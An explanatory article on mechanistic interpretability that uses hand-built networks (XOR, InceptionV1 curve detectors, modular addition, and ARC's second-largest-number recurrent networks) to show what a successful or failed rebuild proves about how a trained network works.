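# Hand-built minimal circuits as a test of whether a trained neural network has been understood

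## What a hand-built network can show about a trained one

A neural network is a computer program that uses many adjustable stored numbers to turn input numbers into output numbers. An optimisation procedure almost always finds the stored numbers from examples, and the resulting network may do its task very well without anyone, including the people who trained it, knowing how. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the inside of a trained network to find out. Their result is a mechanism claim, which is a statement of the steps by which that particular network computes its output.

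One way to test a claim about how a trained network does its task is to build a second network by hand, setting every stored number according to the claimed design instead of training it. Someone who understands how the first network works should be able to build another that works the same way. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, used a hand-built network as one of seven arguments that certain neurons in an image-recognition network detect curves, and other researchers have since built networks by hand for arithmetic and for small problems about sequences. A successful build proves less than it may seem to, though, and a network with nine adjustable numbers is enough to show why.

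### Neurons, layers and parameters

A neural network is built from neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products and a number called a bias, and passes the total through a fixed function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative totals into zero. The bend at zero is essential because without it a stack of neurons could only compute a linear function of its inputs, however many layers it has, as Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016) point out in the textbook chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks*.

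A layer is a group of neurons that all receive the same inputs. In a feedforward network, each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, and the layers between the input and the final output are called hidden layers. The parameters are the network's adjustable numbers, its weights and biases. A layer with n inputs and m neurons has n × m weights and m biases, so a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output neuron has (2×3 + 3) + (3×3 + 3) + (3×1 + 1) = 25 parameters.

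Two other designs will matter. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a set of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. The recurrent networks in ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained models from the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation, follow the rule

h(t+1) = ReLU(A·h(t) + B·x(t)),

where x(t) is the item at step t, h(t) is the hidden state and A and B are grids of weights. A third grid, C, turns the last hidden state into the output. With 16 hidden neurons and sequences of ten numbers, A holds 16×16 weights, B holds 16 and C holds 10×16, which makes 432 parameters (these networks have no biases). The network uses A and B again at every step, but each stored number counts once.

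A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, keeps a list of numbers for each position in the sequence and moves information between positions by attention. An attention head scores every position it can read, converts the scores into proportions that add up to one, and collects information from the positions in those proportions. Ordinary layers then process each position separately. If the lists have length d and the head works internally with lists of length k, the head has four grids of d × k weights: two for the scores, one for the information it collects, and one for writing the result back.

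Training starts from random parameters. A loss function summarizes the network's errors on a set of examples as one number, such as the average squared difference between the output and the right answer. Gradient descent computes how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. Accuracy, the share of inputs the network gets right, is a coarser measure than the loss.

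### Exclusive or, by hand

Exclusive or (XOR) takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A single neuron that returns 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0, and 0 otherwise, cannot compute it. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, trace this result to a 1969 proof by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. The neuron is correct on (0,0) only if b ≤ 0, and on (1,0) and (0,1) only if w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0. Adding the last two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + b > −b ≥ 0, so the neuron also returns 1 on (1,1), where the correct output is 0.

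Two hidden neurons are enough. The solution that Goodfellow and colleagues wrote down by hand is

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

The first hidden neuron counts how many of the two inputs are 1. The second is zero unless both inputs are 1. The output neuron, which has no ReLU, takes the count and subtracts 2 if both inputs are 1.

| x₁, x₂ | First hidden neuron | Second hidden neuron | Output |
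|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The network gets all four answers right. It has four weights into the hidden layer (all equal to 1), two hidden biases (0 and −1), two output weights (1 and −2) and an output bias of 0, which makes nine parameters. Two of these are zero, so counting only the non-zero ones gives seven. Both counts are valid, so a comparison of sizes means little without a stated counting rule.

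Gradient descent would usually not find weights as tidy as these, Goodfellow and colleagues add, and where it ends depends on where it starts. A trained network could give the same four answers with 25 parameters, or with 25 million. It could also give them with exactly nine parameters and a different method. Consider

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

In the difference network, one hidden neuron is active only on (1,0), the other is active only on (0,1), and the output neuron adds them. This network does no counting, but it matches the counting network on all four inputs and has the same number of layers, neurons and parameters. Their outputs differ only on inputs outside the task. For example, at (0.5, 0.5) the counting network returns 1 and the difference network returns 0.

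### The test and its outcomes

The test begins with a claim about the trained network's mechanism that is precise enough to build from. For XOR, "the network compares its inputs" is too vague, since both designs above fit it. The builder then sets the weights by hand to carry out the claimed steps, and compares the result with the trained network in behaviour, internal parts and size. The builder should be able to justify every number in the hand-built network from the claim. If gradient descent sets some of the weights, their success is not evidence that anyone understood them.

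| Result of the build | What it supports | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| It fails at the task | The claim is wrong or incomplete | The claim is right and the builder made a mistake |
| It works | The claimed mechanism suffices for the task | The trained network does something else |
| It works with fewer parameters | The trained network has slack, or works differently | Either one, or both |
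| It needs more parameters for equal accuracy | The trained network uses something that the claim lacks | The builder was wasteful |

A failed attempt to build the network by hand is often the most useful result, because it can expose a step missing from the verbal explanation. The strongest failure is a proof that the construction is impossible, as with a claim that some network computes XOR with one neuron. Usually the builder has no proof and simply could not get the network to work, so how much the failure counts against the explanation depends on how hard the builder tried.

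Success is harder to interpret. It shows that a trained network could be using the same method, but not that it is. The counting network would work just as well if every trained XOR network used differences instead. A hand-built network can also be too accurate to be a faithful copy. ARC built a 22-neuron counterpart to a trained recurrent network with 16 hidden neurons, whose task was to find the position of the second-largest of ten numbers. The hand-built network reached 99% accuracy, against 95.3% for the trained one. It is better at the task but worse as a copy, because a full account of the trained network would also reproduce its mistakes, and on at least 3.7% of inputs the hand-built network must be right where the trained one is wrong.

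Size gives a different kind of evidence. A working network, whether hand-built or trained, sets an upper limit on how many parameters the task needs, but the task may need fewer. So when a nine-parameter network does the work of a 25-parameter one, the larger network has more parameters than the task requires. It may carry out the same steps with redundant copies, or use a longer method that training happened to reach first. The reverse case is more informative. If the best available hand-built network needs more parameters than the trained one to reach the same accuracy, the explanation behind the build misses whatever lets the trained network use fewer. ARC's pair only partly fits this case because the accuracies differ, but the researchers did not find counterparts in the hand-built network for most of the trained network's hidden neurons.

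Olah and colleagues use "circuit" to mean a part of a network's computation, made up of features and the weighted connections between them. In these comparisons, a minimal circuit is the smallest one known to do a task to a stated accuracy, under a stated way of counting size. The phrase is also used in a separate theoretical question, whether the smallest program for a task could contain an unwanted optimiser with aims of its own. Paul Christiano raised this question in *Open question* (2018), and Evan Hubinger took it up in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019).

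### Three strengths of evidence

Behavioural match, meaning that the hand-built and trained networks give the same outputs on the inputs tested, is the weakest evidence that they work alike. The counting and difference networks for XOR give the same outputs on every possible input, even though they compute them differently. Testing more inputs helps, as does checking that the two networks make the same errors, but outputs are never direct evidence of what happens inside a network.

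The next step up is correspondence, a mapping from parts of the hand-built network to parts of the trained one that do the same job. Two parts do the same job if they respond to the same facts about the input and changing them has the same effects downstream. Comparing the weights number by number won't establish this, because networks with different weights can compute the same function. For example, doubling the weights and bias going into a ReLU neuron and halving the weights coming out leaves the network's function unchanged. So does reordering the neurons within a layer, along with their connections.

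Researchers test the second half of that by intervening on the network. In an ablation, they remove or overwrite part of it and see what stops working. Setting the second hidden neuron to zero distinguishes the two XOR designs. The counting network outputs 0, 1, 1, 2 on the four inputs in the order of the table, so it is wrong only on (1,1). The difference network outputs 0, 0, 1, 0 and is wrong only on (0,1). A more refined intervention records the value of some internal part while the network runs on one input, then writes that value into a run on another input. If the claimed mechanism correctly predicts the output after every such swap, the mapping passes the test perfectly.

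Even a perfect result on the swap test may not settle which algorithm a network uses. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained the 25-parameter network described earlier, with its two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR. They tested two algorithms closely related to the two hand-built designs: "at least one input, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first". They searched the ways of assigning each algorithm's intermediate steps to groups of neurons and found 159 assignments that passed the swap test perfectly, including some for each algorithm. They also checked every possible sub-network and found 85 that still computed XOR without error. On average, each of these could be read as a diagram of logic gates in more than 500 consistent ways. When they repeated the work on many networks with hidden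 layers of two to five neurons, fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect assignment, and the typical number of perfect assignments rose steeply with network size.

This is a serious problem for anyone who takes a found correspondence as proof, but XOR is about as permissive a test as possible. It has only four inputs, and a network with spare neurons allows many explanations of so little behaviour. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of acceptable explanations fell, at least up to four gates. Richer tasks may therefore narrow the choice, though not necessarily to one. How the researcher found the mapping also matters. A search over thousands of candidates is likely to turn up something that fits. A researcher who names the neurons in advance, and predicts which inputs will go wrong when each is removed, runs a much greater risk of being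 refuted.

Substitution is the strongest of the three kinds of evidence. The researcher replaces the parts of the trained network that the claim covers with hand-built parts, and runs the rest unchanged. Suppose a trained network computed XOR by differences, and a researcher who thought it used counting replaced its first hidden neuron with ReLU(x₁ + x₂). The outputs would become 0, 2, 1, 2 instead of 0, 1, 1, 0, even though the same neuron would work in a network that computed XOR by counting.

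Substitution is a demanding test because the researcher did not design the surrounding network. Its later layers depend on whatever the original part supplied, including details of scale and timing that the mechanism claim may have left out. A success proves less when the researcher replaces more of the network. Replacing the whole network tests only whether the behaviour matches, and a large hand-built part can produce the right signals through a different mechanism. Replacing single neurons or small groups leaves much less room for this. The result also needs a baseline, which is the trained network's accuracy with the part deleted. If deleting the part barely lowers accuracy, a hand-built replacement will probably barely lower it too, whether or not the claim behind the replacement is true.

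## Rebuilding a trained mechanism by hand: curve detectors and modular addition

The XOR networks are small enough to check with pencil and paper. In 2020 and 2021, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and their colleagues applied the same test to part of InceptionV1, a 2014 network that classifies photographs. The part they rebuilt ends in the curve detectors, ten neurons partway through the network. Each responds most strongly to a curved line or boundary at one orientation.

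### From edges to curves

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network. Each neuron's weights cover only a small patch of the image, and the network applies the same weights at every position, so each neuron produces a grid of outputs instead of one number. The weights connecting two neurons also form a small grid, which is 5×5 for the curve detectors. Each weight sets how strongly the earlier neuron's activity at one offset from the centre of the patch raises or lowers the later neuron's total.

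The circuit starts from Gabor filters, which are neurons near the input that respond to an edge at a particular angle. The following layers build lines from edges, then early curves from lines, and finally full curves from lines and early curves. Every stage relies on the fact that a short stretch of a curve looks like a straight line, the tangent. A curve detector therefore has positive weights from line and early curve detectors along the arc, each matching the arc's direction at that place.

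Olah and colleagues found this arc in the weights. The 5×5 grid of weights connecting an early curve detector to a full one of the same orientation has strong positive entries along the curve and small negative or zero entries around them. Early detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights all along the arc. Without that inhibition, a busy texture with edges in every direction could excite all ten curve detectors at once.

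The ten detectors are nearly rotated copies of one another, and their weights rotate with them. A program can therefore store one pattern of weights and rotate it to each orientation. Rohin Shah, who summarized the work in the Alignment Newsletter, estimated that this symmetry reduces what a person has to understand by a factor of about 50.

Olah built the replica as a "clean room" exercise, setting the weights without looking at the original ones. According to his slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, it covered hundreds of neurons over five layers, and a small Python program filled in the weights. Shah puts the size at around 50,000 parameters. Working this way kept out weights that Olah could not explain, but the replica was not an independent guess at how the trained network works. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) credit him with both the hand-built network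 and the earliest understanding of how the trained network makes curves from lines and edges.

The researchers compared the two sets of neurons using tuning curves, which plot a neuron's response as one property of the image changes. They drew artificial curves with many radii and orientations and measured how strongly the natural and hand-built neurons responded to each. A natural curve detector responds most strongly at its preferred orientation and less as the curve turns away from it, while the detector for the next orientation becomes active. Cammarata and colleagues report that the hand-built neurons approximate the natural ones across the range they tested. This is better evidence than a match between two networks' final answers would be, because it covers ten separate signals in the middle of the network, each of which has to vary correctly with both the radius and the orientation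 of the curve.

### Limits of the curve comparison

Plain drawings of curves are an easy test, though. The natural detectors keep working when a curve's colour or texture changes, but Shah notes that the hand-built ones were not robust to such changes. So the account from edges to lines to curves leaves out something the trained network does. The missing part may lie among the many smaller weights into the curve detectors, whose role Olah and colleagues had already said they did not understand. A comparison on drawings alone would not reveal this gap.

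Matching responses also don't show whether the rest of InceptionV1 could use the hand-built neurons. In a 2021 80,000 Hours interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said that researchers can start from a network with all its weights at zero, write in the weights by hand, and splice the result into the original in place of the part they understood. Deleting the ten original neurons lowers accuracy, and tuning curves can't show how much of that loss splicing in the hand-built ones would recover.

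A later result casts doubt on whether neurons are the right things to rebuild. The ten detectors leave gaps between their preferred orientations, and Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used sparse autoencoders to look for the missing ones. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few features, each a fixed combination of neurons. Some of the features she found respond to curves at orientations that no single neuron covers. The autoencoder also split a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations, mainly into two features that each respond to one orientation and a weaker feature that still responds to both. When she trained with a stronger penalty on activity, the feature for both orientations shrank and the other two grew.

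Gorton presents this as an early report based on examples, but it suggests that the trained layer uses superposition to hold more curve detectors than it has curve neurons. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons, which causes some interference. A replica with one neuron per detector leaves this out, even if all ten of its tuning curves are perfect. Olah made the general point in a 2023 talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, that until researchers understand the superposition in a network, behaviour they have not accounted for could always appear.

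### Addition on a circle

Modular addition has few enough possible inputs to list them all, unlike the photographs that contain a curve, and the whole mechanism fits in a few formulas. The sum a + b mod p is the remainder when a + b is divided by p, as on a clock face, where 8 + 6 gives 2 mod 12. The network receives a and b, each as a list of p entries with a single 1 marking the number. It produces p scores, called logits, one for each candidate answer c, and its answer is the candidate with the highest score.

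The mechanism places the numbers around a circle. Choose a whole number k between 1 and (p−1)/2, called the frequency, and let w = 2πk/p. The number a becomes the point at angle wa, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). Adding p to a turns the point through k full circles and brings it back to the same place, so the circle takes care of the remainder automatically. To add two numbers, the network adds their angles:

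cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

It then scores each candidate c by how close its angle is to the angle of the sum:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers, so an ordinary final layer can use them as weights to compute the score. When p is prime, the score reaches its maximum of 1 only if a + b − c is a multiple of p, which means c is the right answer.

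If p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4, the sum is 9, so the right answer is 2. The table gives each candidate's score when the network uses one frequency, and when it adds the scores from two or three.

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 1 and 2 | k = 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **2.00** | **3.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
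| 5 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |

One frequency is enough to get the answer right, but the highest-scoring wrong answer is only 0.38 lower. With all three frequencies, the gap is 3.5. Extra frequencies matter much more when p is large. For p = 113, the gap with a single frequency is 1 − cos(2π/113), or about 0.0015, whichever frequency the network uses. Each frequency gives high scores to different wrong answers, so adding several together lowers all the wrong answers relative to the right one.

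### A trained transformer that adds angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found this mechanism in a trained one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 ReLU neurons. They set p = 113 and trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

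Several measurements support the claim that the network adds angles. A Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, showed that the weights that encode the input numbers use only six of the 56 possible frequencies. Later parts of the network make significant use of five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The weights that turn the 512 neurons into scores consist almost entirely of cosines and sines at those five frequencies, and the remainder is under 0.55% of the total size. If the network adds angles, each of these cosines and sines should multiply the matching cosine or sine of w(a+b) at the same frequency. When Nanda and colleagues extracted these ten signals from the neurons, the predicted cosine or sine accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation in each.

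They then removed the five key frequencies, which reduced the network's performance to chance. Removing all the other frequencies instead slightly improved performance. Replacing various components with the corresponding formulas did not hurt performance and sometimes improved it.

In one test, they approximated all 113 × 113 × 113 scores (more than 1.4 million) by a sum of five cosines of the form cos(w(a+b−c)). They fitted one coefficient for each frequency and took everything else from the claimed mechanism. The approximation accounted for 95% of the variation in the scores, and using it reduced the loss on unseen pairs from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. As with ARC's second-largest network, the approximation does the task better than the trained network, so the missing 5% is part of the trained network's behaviour but does not help it add.

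Nanda and colleagues also used the mechanism to study how the network had learned. They tracked the loss with only the key frequencies kept, and the loss with only those frequencies removed. Both changed smoothly well before accuracy jumped. The network first memorized the training pairs, then gradually built the circular mechanism alongside the memorized answers, and finally lost those answers under weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks weights. Accuracy jumped in this last stage, after the mechanism was in place.

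This is strong evidence about one trained network. Five named frequencies had to account for 12,769 inputs, so the result is much harder to get by luck than the XOR mappings that Méloux and colleagues found by searching. But it is not a complete hand-built network, because the formulas specify the products that the middle of the transformer must supply, such as cos(wa)·cos(wb), but not the value of each weight that supplies them.

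### Weights from a formula

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, gave closed-form values for every weight in a simpler network with one hidden layer. Its neurons square their total input instead of applying ReLU. Squaring helps because (x + y)² = x² + 2xy + y² includes the product xy, which the angle formulas need.

Each hidden neuron has its own frequency, and so its own w, along with two fixed angles φ and ψ called phases. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) writes the weights out as cosines. Up to scaling, they are:

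- from input a: cos(wa + φ)
- from input b: cos(wb + ψ)
- to the score of candidate c: cos(wc + φ + ψ)

The neuron adds its two inputs, squares the total and multiplies the result by the output weight. Its contribution to the score of c is therefore

(cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ))² · cos(wc + φ + ψ).

Expanding this with the standard identities for products of cosines gives a sum of cosines. In one of them the phases cancel, leaving ½·cos(w(a+b−c)), the score the mechanism requires. Every other term still contains a phase. If the builder draws the phases at random for each neuron, those terms are as often positive as negative and average out over many neurons. The builder can justify even the random phases from the design, since any well-spread set would work.

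A theorem by Morwani and colleagues, which *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates, explains why training might arrive at weights like these. It applies to networks of this kind that have at least 4(p−1) hidden neurons and the largest possible margin, which is the lead of the right answer over the best wrong one. In every such network, each neuron's weights are cosines of a single frequency, its output phase is the sum of its two input phases, and every frequency appears in at least one neuron.

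For p = 113, 4(p−1) is 448 neurons. Each has 113 weights for a, 113 for b and 113 for the scores, so the network has 151,872 parameters, while the complete table of answers has only 12,769 entries. The theorem does not set a lower limit on how many neurons the task needs, but this example shows that a network can be fully understood and still be far from minimal. A parameter count may also reflect little of what a person had to specify, since a frequency and two phases determine all 339 of a neuron's weights, apart from their scale.

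Trained networks of the same design resemble the formula. In *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024), a network with 5,000 hidden neurons learned to add four numbers mod 11, and its neurons developed periodic weights qualitatively similar to those of the analytic solution. Gromov also kept his weights and replaced the squaring with other functions. The network still solved the task, though he had no proof of why. With GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, it reached 100% accuracy only at very large width. One extension of the design failed because it needed a square root mod p, and a number can have two such roots. Its accuracy stayed at about 51%.

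However, Gromov's network differs from the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied. The networks in the theorem use all 56 frequencies, while the transformer relied on five. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports the same contrast in earlier work, where networks with one hidden layer used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers and one-layer transformers used far fewer.

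### Two algorithms for the same sums

Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found a deeper difference than the number of frequencies. They call the mechanism described so far the Clock. They report that networks structurally similar to the ones Nanda and colleagues trained tend to use a different method, the Pizza, which gives the same answers.

The Clock combines the two numbers by multiplying their coordinates. The Pizza instead averages the two points on the circle and works out the answer from the midpoint alone. The midpoint's angle is either halfway between the two points' angles or directly opposite that, and doubling it gives the angle of the sum in both cases. But the midpoint gets closer to the centre as the points get farther apart, so two points that are almost opposite each other give only a weak signal.

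A small change to the closed-form weights is enough to produce a network of this kind. Suppose the builder uses the same phase for both inputs, so that φ = ψ in every neuron. The neuron then responds only to the sum of the two points. When the builder expands the squares, two more terms lose their phases and survive the averaging. On the scale where the original network gives cos(w(a+b−c)), the new score at each frequency is

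(1 + cos(w(a−b))) · cos(w(a+b−c)).

The factor in front is never zero when p is an odd prime, so the right answer still comes out on top if the network has enough neurons. But the size of its score now depends on the difference between a and b. For p = 7 and k = 1, these are the scores of the right answer for four pairs that all add up to 2:

| Pair (a, b) | Separate phases (Clock) | Shared phase (Pizza type) |
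|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| (5, 4) | 1.00 | 1.62 |
| (0, 2) | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| (3, 6) | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The two networks have the same layers and give the same answers. The version with the shared phase needs a third fewer parameters per neuron, because both inputs share one set of stored weights. As with XOR, building it would not show that a trained network adds this way.

The formulas give two ways to tell the Clock from the Pizza. The first is to vary a − b and measure the score of the right answer, which stays constant in the Clock but rises and falls in the Pizza. The second is to move the internal point for a slightly, then move the point for b by the same amount instead, and compare the effects. In the Pizza the effects are identical, because only the sum of the two points matters. In the Clock, the effect of moving one point depends on where the other is.

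Only some of the evidence from Nanda and colleagues distinguishes the two algorithms. Removing the key frequencies would badly impair either one, because both use angles at those frequencies, so that ablation confirms only that the network works on circles. The five-cosine approximation distinguishes them better. It allows no dependence on a − b, so it would have explained only about two thirds of the variation in the scores if they had followed the shared-phase formula. It would have explained about four fifths if they had followed a version that uses absolute values, which pairs of ReLU neurons can compute, instead of squares. It actually explained 95%, which fits the Clock much better.

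Which algorithm a network learns depends on details unrelated to the task. Zhong and colleagues found that networks switched sharply between Clock and Pizza as they varied the network's width and the strength of its attention. The role of attention makes sense, because a head that attends to both numbers in equal, constant proportions averages them, and the Pizza works from that average. A head whose proportions depend on the input can multiply one quantity by another, as the Clock requires. The researchers also found networks that run several imperfect copies of the Pizza in parallel, and some with more complicated solutions. The extra copies are plausibly useful because copies at different frequencies give faint signals for different pairs of numbers, so one copy's signal can be strong where another's is faint.

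Researchers have tried to unify these mechanisms under one description. One approach treats adding angles as a special case of composing operations, which extends the description from modular addition to permutations. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* argues for a single abstract algorithm behind the networks that learn modular addition. This need not contradict Zhong and colleagues, because Clock and Pizza are the same algorithm at an abstract level and differ only in the details below it. Both place numbers on circles at several frequencies and pick the candidate on which the circles agree. But to set weights by hand, a builder has to choose between multiplying and averaging. A description that covers both applies to more networks but leaves out details needed to build any particular one.

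### Multiplication and a misleading transform

Multiplication mod p gives a recent example of a construction that works but describes the trained network badly. Researchers had applied the Fourier transform that works for addition to networks trained on multiplication, and found a dense mixture of all frequencies. An earlier closed-form solution had the same dense mixture, so multiplication seemed to need a messier mechanism than addition.

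*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the density comes from using the wrong transform. When p is prime, every number from 1 to p−1 is a power of a single number mod p. For p = 7 that number can be 3, whose powers 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5 mod 7. Since 5 is 3⁵ and 4 is 3⁴, their product is 3⁹. The powers repeat every six steps, so 3⁹ equals 3³, which is 6 mod 7, the same as 20 mod 7. Multiplication therefore becomes addition of the exponents, called discrete logarithms, which a network can do on a circle.

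Under the transform that matches this structure, the same trained weights become sparse and the neurons separate cleanly into groups by frequency. The dense solution is still a valid way to multiply, but it resembled the trained networks only because researchers had examined them with a tool made for addition.

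## Finding the second-largest number: networks of 10, 32 and 432 parameters

Modular addition gave researchers a pattern to look for, because a Fourier transform quickly shows whether a network places numbers on circles. Finding the position of the second-largest number in a short list is easy to program, but the task doesn't suggest what the solution will look like in a network's weights. Researchers can fully explain a trained network that does this for two numbers, but not yet one that does it for ten.

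The networks come from AlgZoo, a collection ARC released in January 2026. It contains recurrent networks and transformers for four families of simple tasks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters each. ARC's researchers think the field has put too much effort into partly understanding enormous networks and too little into completely understanding slightly complicated ones. They regard completely understanding the latter as practically a prerequisite for fully understanding language models.

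Every network for the second-largest task follows the recurrent rule given earlier, h(t+1) = ReLU(A·h(t) + B·x(t)), with the hidden state starting at zero. After the last number, the matrix C turns the hidden state into a score for each position in the list. With d hidden neurons and a list of n numbers, B has d weights, A has d² and C has nd, for a total of d + d² + nd parameters. ARC measures accuracy on lists of numbers drawn independently from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

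| Numbers in the list | Hidden neurons | Parameters | Trained accuracy | Hand-built accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 | 99.99% | 100% |
| 3 | 4 | 4 + 16 + 12 = 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 10 | 16 | 16 + 256 + 160 = 432 | 95.3% | 99%, with 22 hidden neurons |

The hand-built network is more accurate in every row, but ARC does not claim to understand the largest trained network. It is confident that it fully understands the smallest and thinks it more or less understands the middle one.

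### Ten parameters, worked in full

With two numbers, the second-largest is simply the smaller one. The difficulty is that the network reads x₀ before x₁, so it has to keep x₀ in its hidden neurons, which can't hold negative values. ARC's hand-built network gets around this by using one neuron for each sign. Call them the up neuron and the down neuron, since one ends up active when the list rises and the other when it falls. Every weight is +1 or −1:

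up(t+1) = ReLU(x(t) − up(t) + down(t))

down(t+1) = ReLU(−x(t) + up(t) − down(t))

The score for position 0 is up − down, and the score for position 1 is down − up.

Both neurons start at zero, so after the first number they hold ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀). If x₀ is positive, the up neuron holds x₀ and the down neuron holds 0. If x₀ is negative, the up neuron holds 0 and the down neuron holds −x₀. Either way, up − down equals x₀. At the second step, the total going into the up neuron is therefore x₁ − x₀, and the total going into the down neuron is x₀ − x₁. The hidden state ends as

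up = ReLU(x₁ − x₀), down = ReLU(x₀ − x₁)

whatever the sign of x₀. The scores are then x₁ − x₀ for position 0 and x₀ − x₁ for position 1, so the smaller number always gets the higher score. Here are two runs:

| Input (x₀, x₁) | Up and down after x₀ | Totals at the second step | Up and down after x₁ | Scores | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 2) | 0.5, 0 | 1.5, −1.5 | 1.5, 0 | 1.5, −1.5 | Position 0 |
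| (−1, −3) | 0, 1 | −2, 2 | 0, 2 | −2, 2 | Position 1 |

The trained network is a slightly distorted version of this design. ARC rescaled the trained network's two hidden neurons so that the weights from the input became +1 and −1, which leaves the network's function unchanged. Every other weight then has the same sign as in the hand-built network. The weights that connect each neuron to itself are at most 1 in size, and the weights that connect the neurons to each other are at least 1.

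For a positive x₀, the final hidden state is therefore

up = ReLU(x₁ − p·x₀), down = ReLU(r·x₀ − x₁),

where p is at most 1 and r is at least 1. If x₁ is smaller than p·x₀, only the down neuron is active and the network correctly picks position 1. If x₁ is larger than r·x₀, only the up neuron is active and the network correctly picks position 0. In between, both neurons are active and the answer depends on the output weights. Let u be the strength with which the up neuron favours position 0, and v the strength with which the down neuron favours position 1. The network switches from one answer to the other where

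u·(x₁ − p·x₀) = v·(r·x₀ − x₁).

This line coincides with x₁ = x₀ only if u·(1 − p) = v·(r − 1), so the two distortions have to cancel. A negative x₀ leads to a similar condition on the other two weights in A. The hand-built network meets both conditions by setting all four sizes to 1, which is the tidiest choice but not the only one. If u = v, for example, p = 0.5 and r = 1.5 would also be exactly right for every positive x₀.

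Training came very close to meeting the conditions. When both neurons are active, the network in effect compares a multiple of x₀ with a multiple of x₁, and the two multipliers are equal to within about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048. If each pair of inputs is plotted as a point on a plane, the correct boundary is a diagonal line through the origin. A slope that is off by 1/2,048 tilts the boundary by half that much in radians. The network is wrong in the two thin wedges between the tilted boundary and the correct one, which together span 1/2,048 radians out of 2π. The bell curve spreads the points evenly in all directions, so the network should err on about 1 pair in 13,000, which is very close to the error rate ARC measured.

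This result is more complete than any of the comparisons for curves or modular addition. The hand-built and trained networks are the same size, each hidden neuron in one has a counterpart in the other, and the weights explain the trained network's mistakes as well as its successes. Because the hand-built network makes no mistakes, explaining those of the trained network also required describing how its weights differ from the hand-built ones.

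### Predicting accuracy from the weights

ARC's researchers require this kind of prediction from an explanation. They treat an explanation of a trained network as a mechanistic estimate, which is a prediction of the network's accuracy deduced from its weights rather than measured on sampled inputs. (Strictly, the prediction should be of the loss, but they treat the two as close enough.) A mechanistic estimate can be very poor. For example, if a network chooses among ten positions, someone could estimate its accuracy at 10% without looking at the weights.

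One way to grade a mechanistic estimate of a network's accuracy is to compare it with random sampling, which means running the network on random lists and counting the right answers. More runs give a more precise figure. A good mechanistic estimate should have at most the same average squared error as sampling for the same amount of computation. The estimate for the ten-parameter network easily meets this standard, because a handful of operations gave the accuracy to within 1 part in 13,000, which would have taken tens of thousands of random samples. ARC conjectures that an estimation method at least as good as sampling always exists, given suitable advice about the network's structure, and calls this the matching sampling principle.

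ARC's other grading method, surprise accounting, measures in bits how much luck the explanation leaves unexplained. If an explanation relies on checking a fact that could equally well have turned out either way, the check costs one bit. If it relies on two numbers being equal to within one part in 2¹¹, that costs 11 bits. Whatever remains surprising about the accuracy after the explanation is added to the total. The ten-parameter network comes to about 40 bits:

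| Step in the explanation | Bits |
|---|---|
| Rescale the hidden neurons | 0 |
| Check the signs of all 10 weights, and whether each of the 4 weights in A is larger than 1 in size | 14 |
| Deduce that the plane of inputs divides into six regions, with a linear formula in each | 0 |
| Check which input has the larger multiplier in the 4 regions where one neuron is active | 4 |
| Check that the multipliers are nearly equal in the 2 regions where both are active | 22 |
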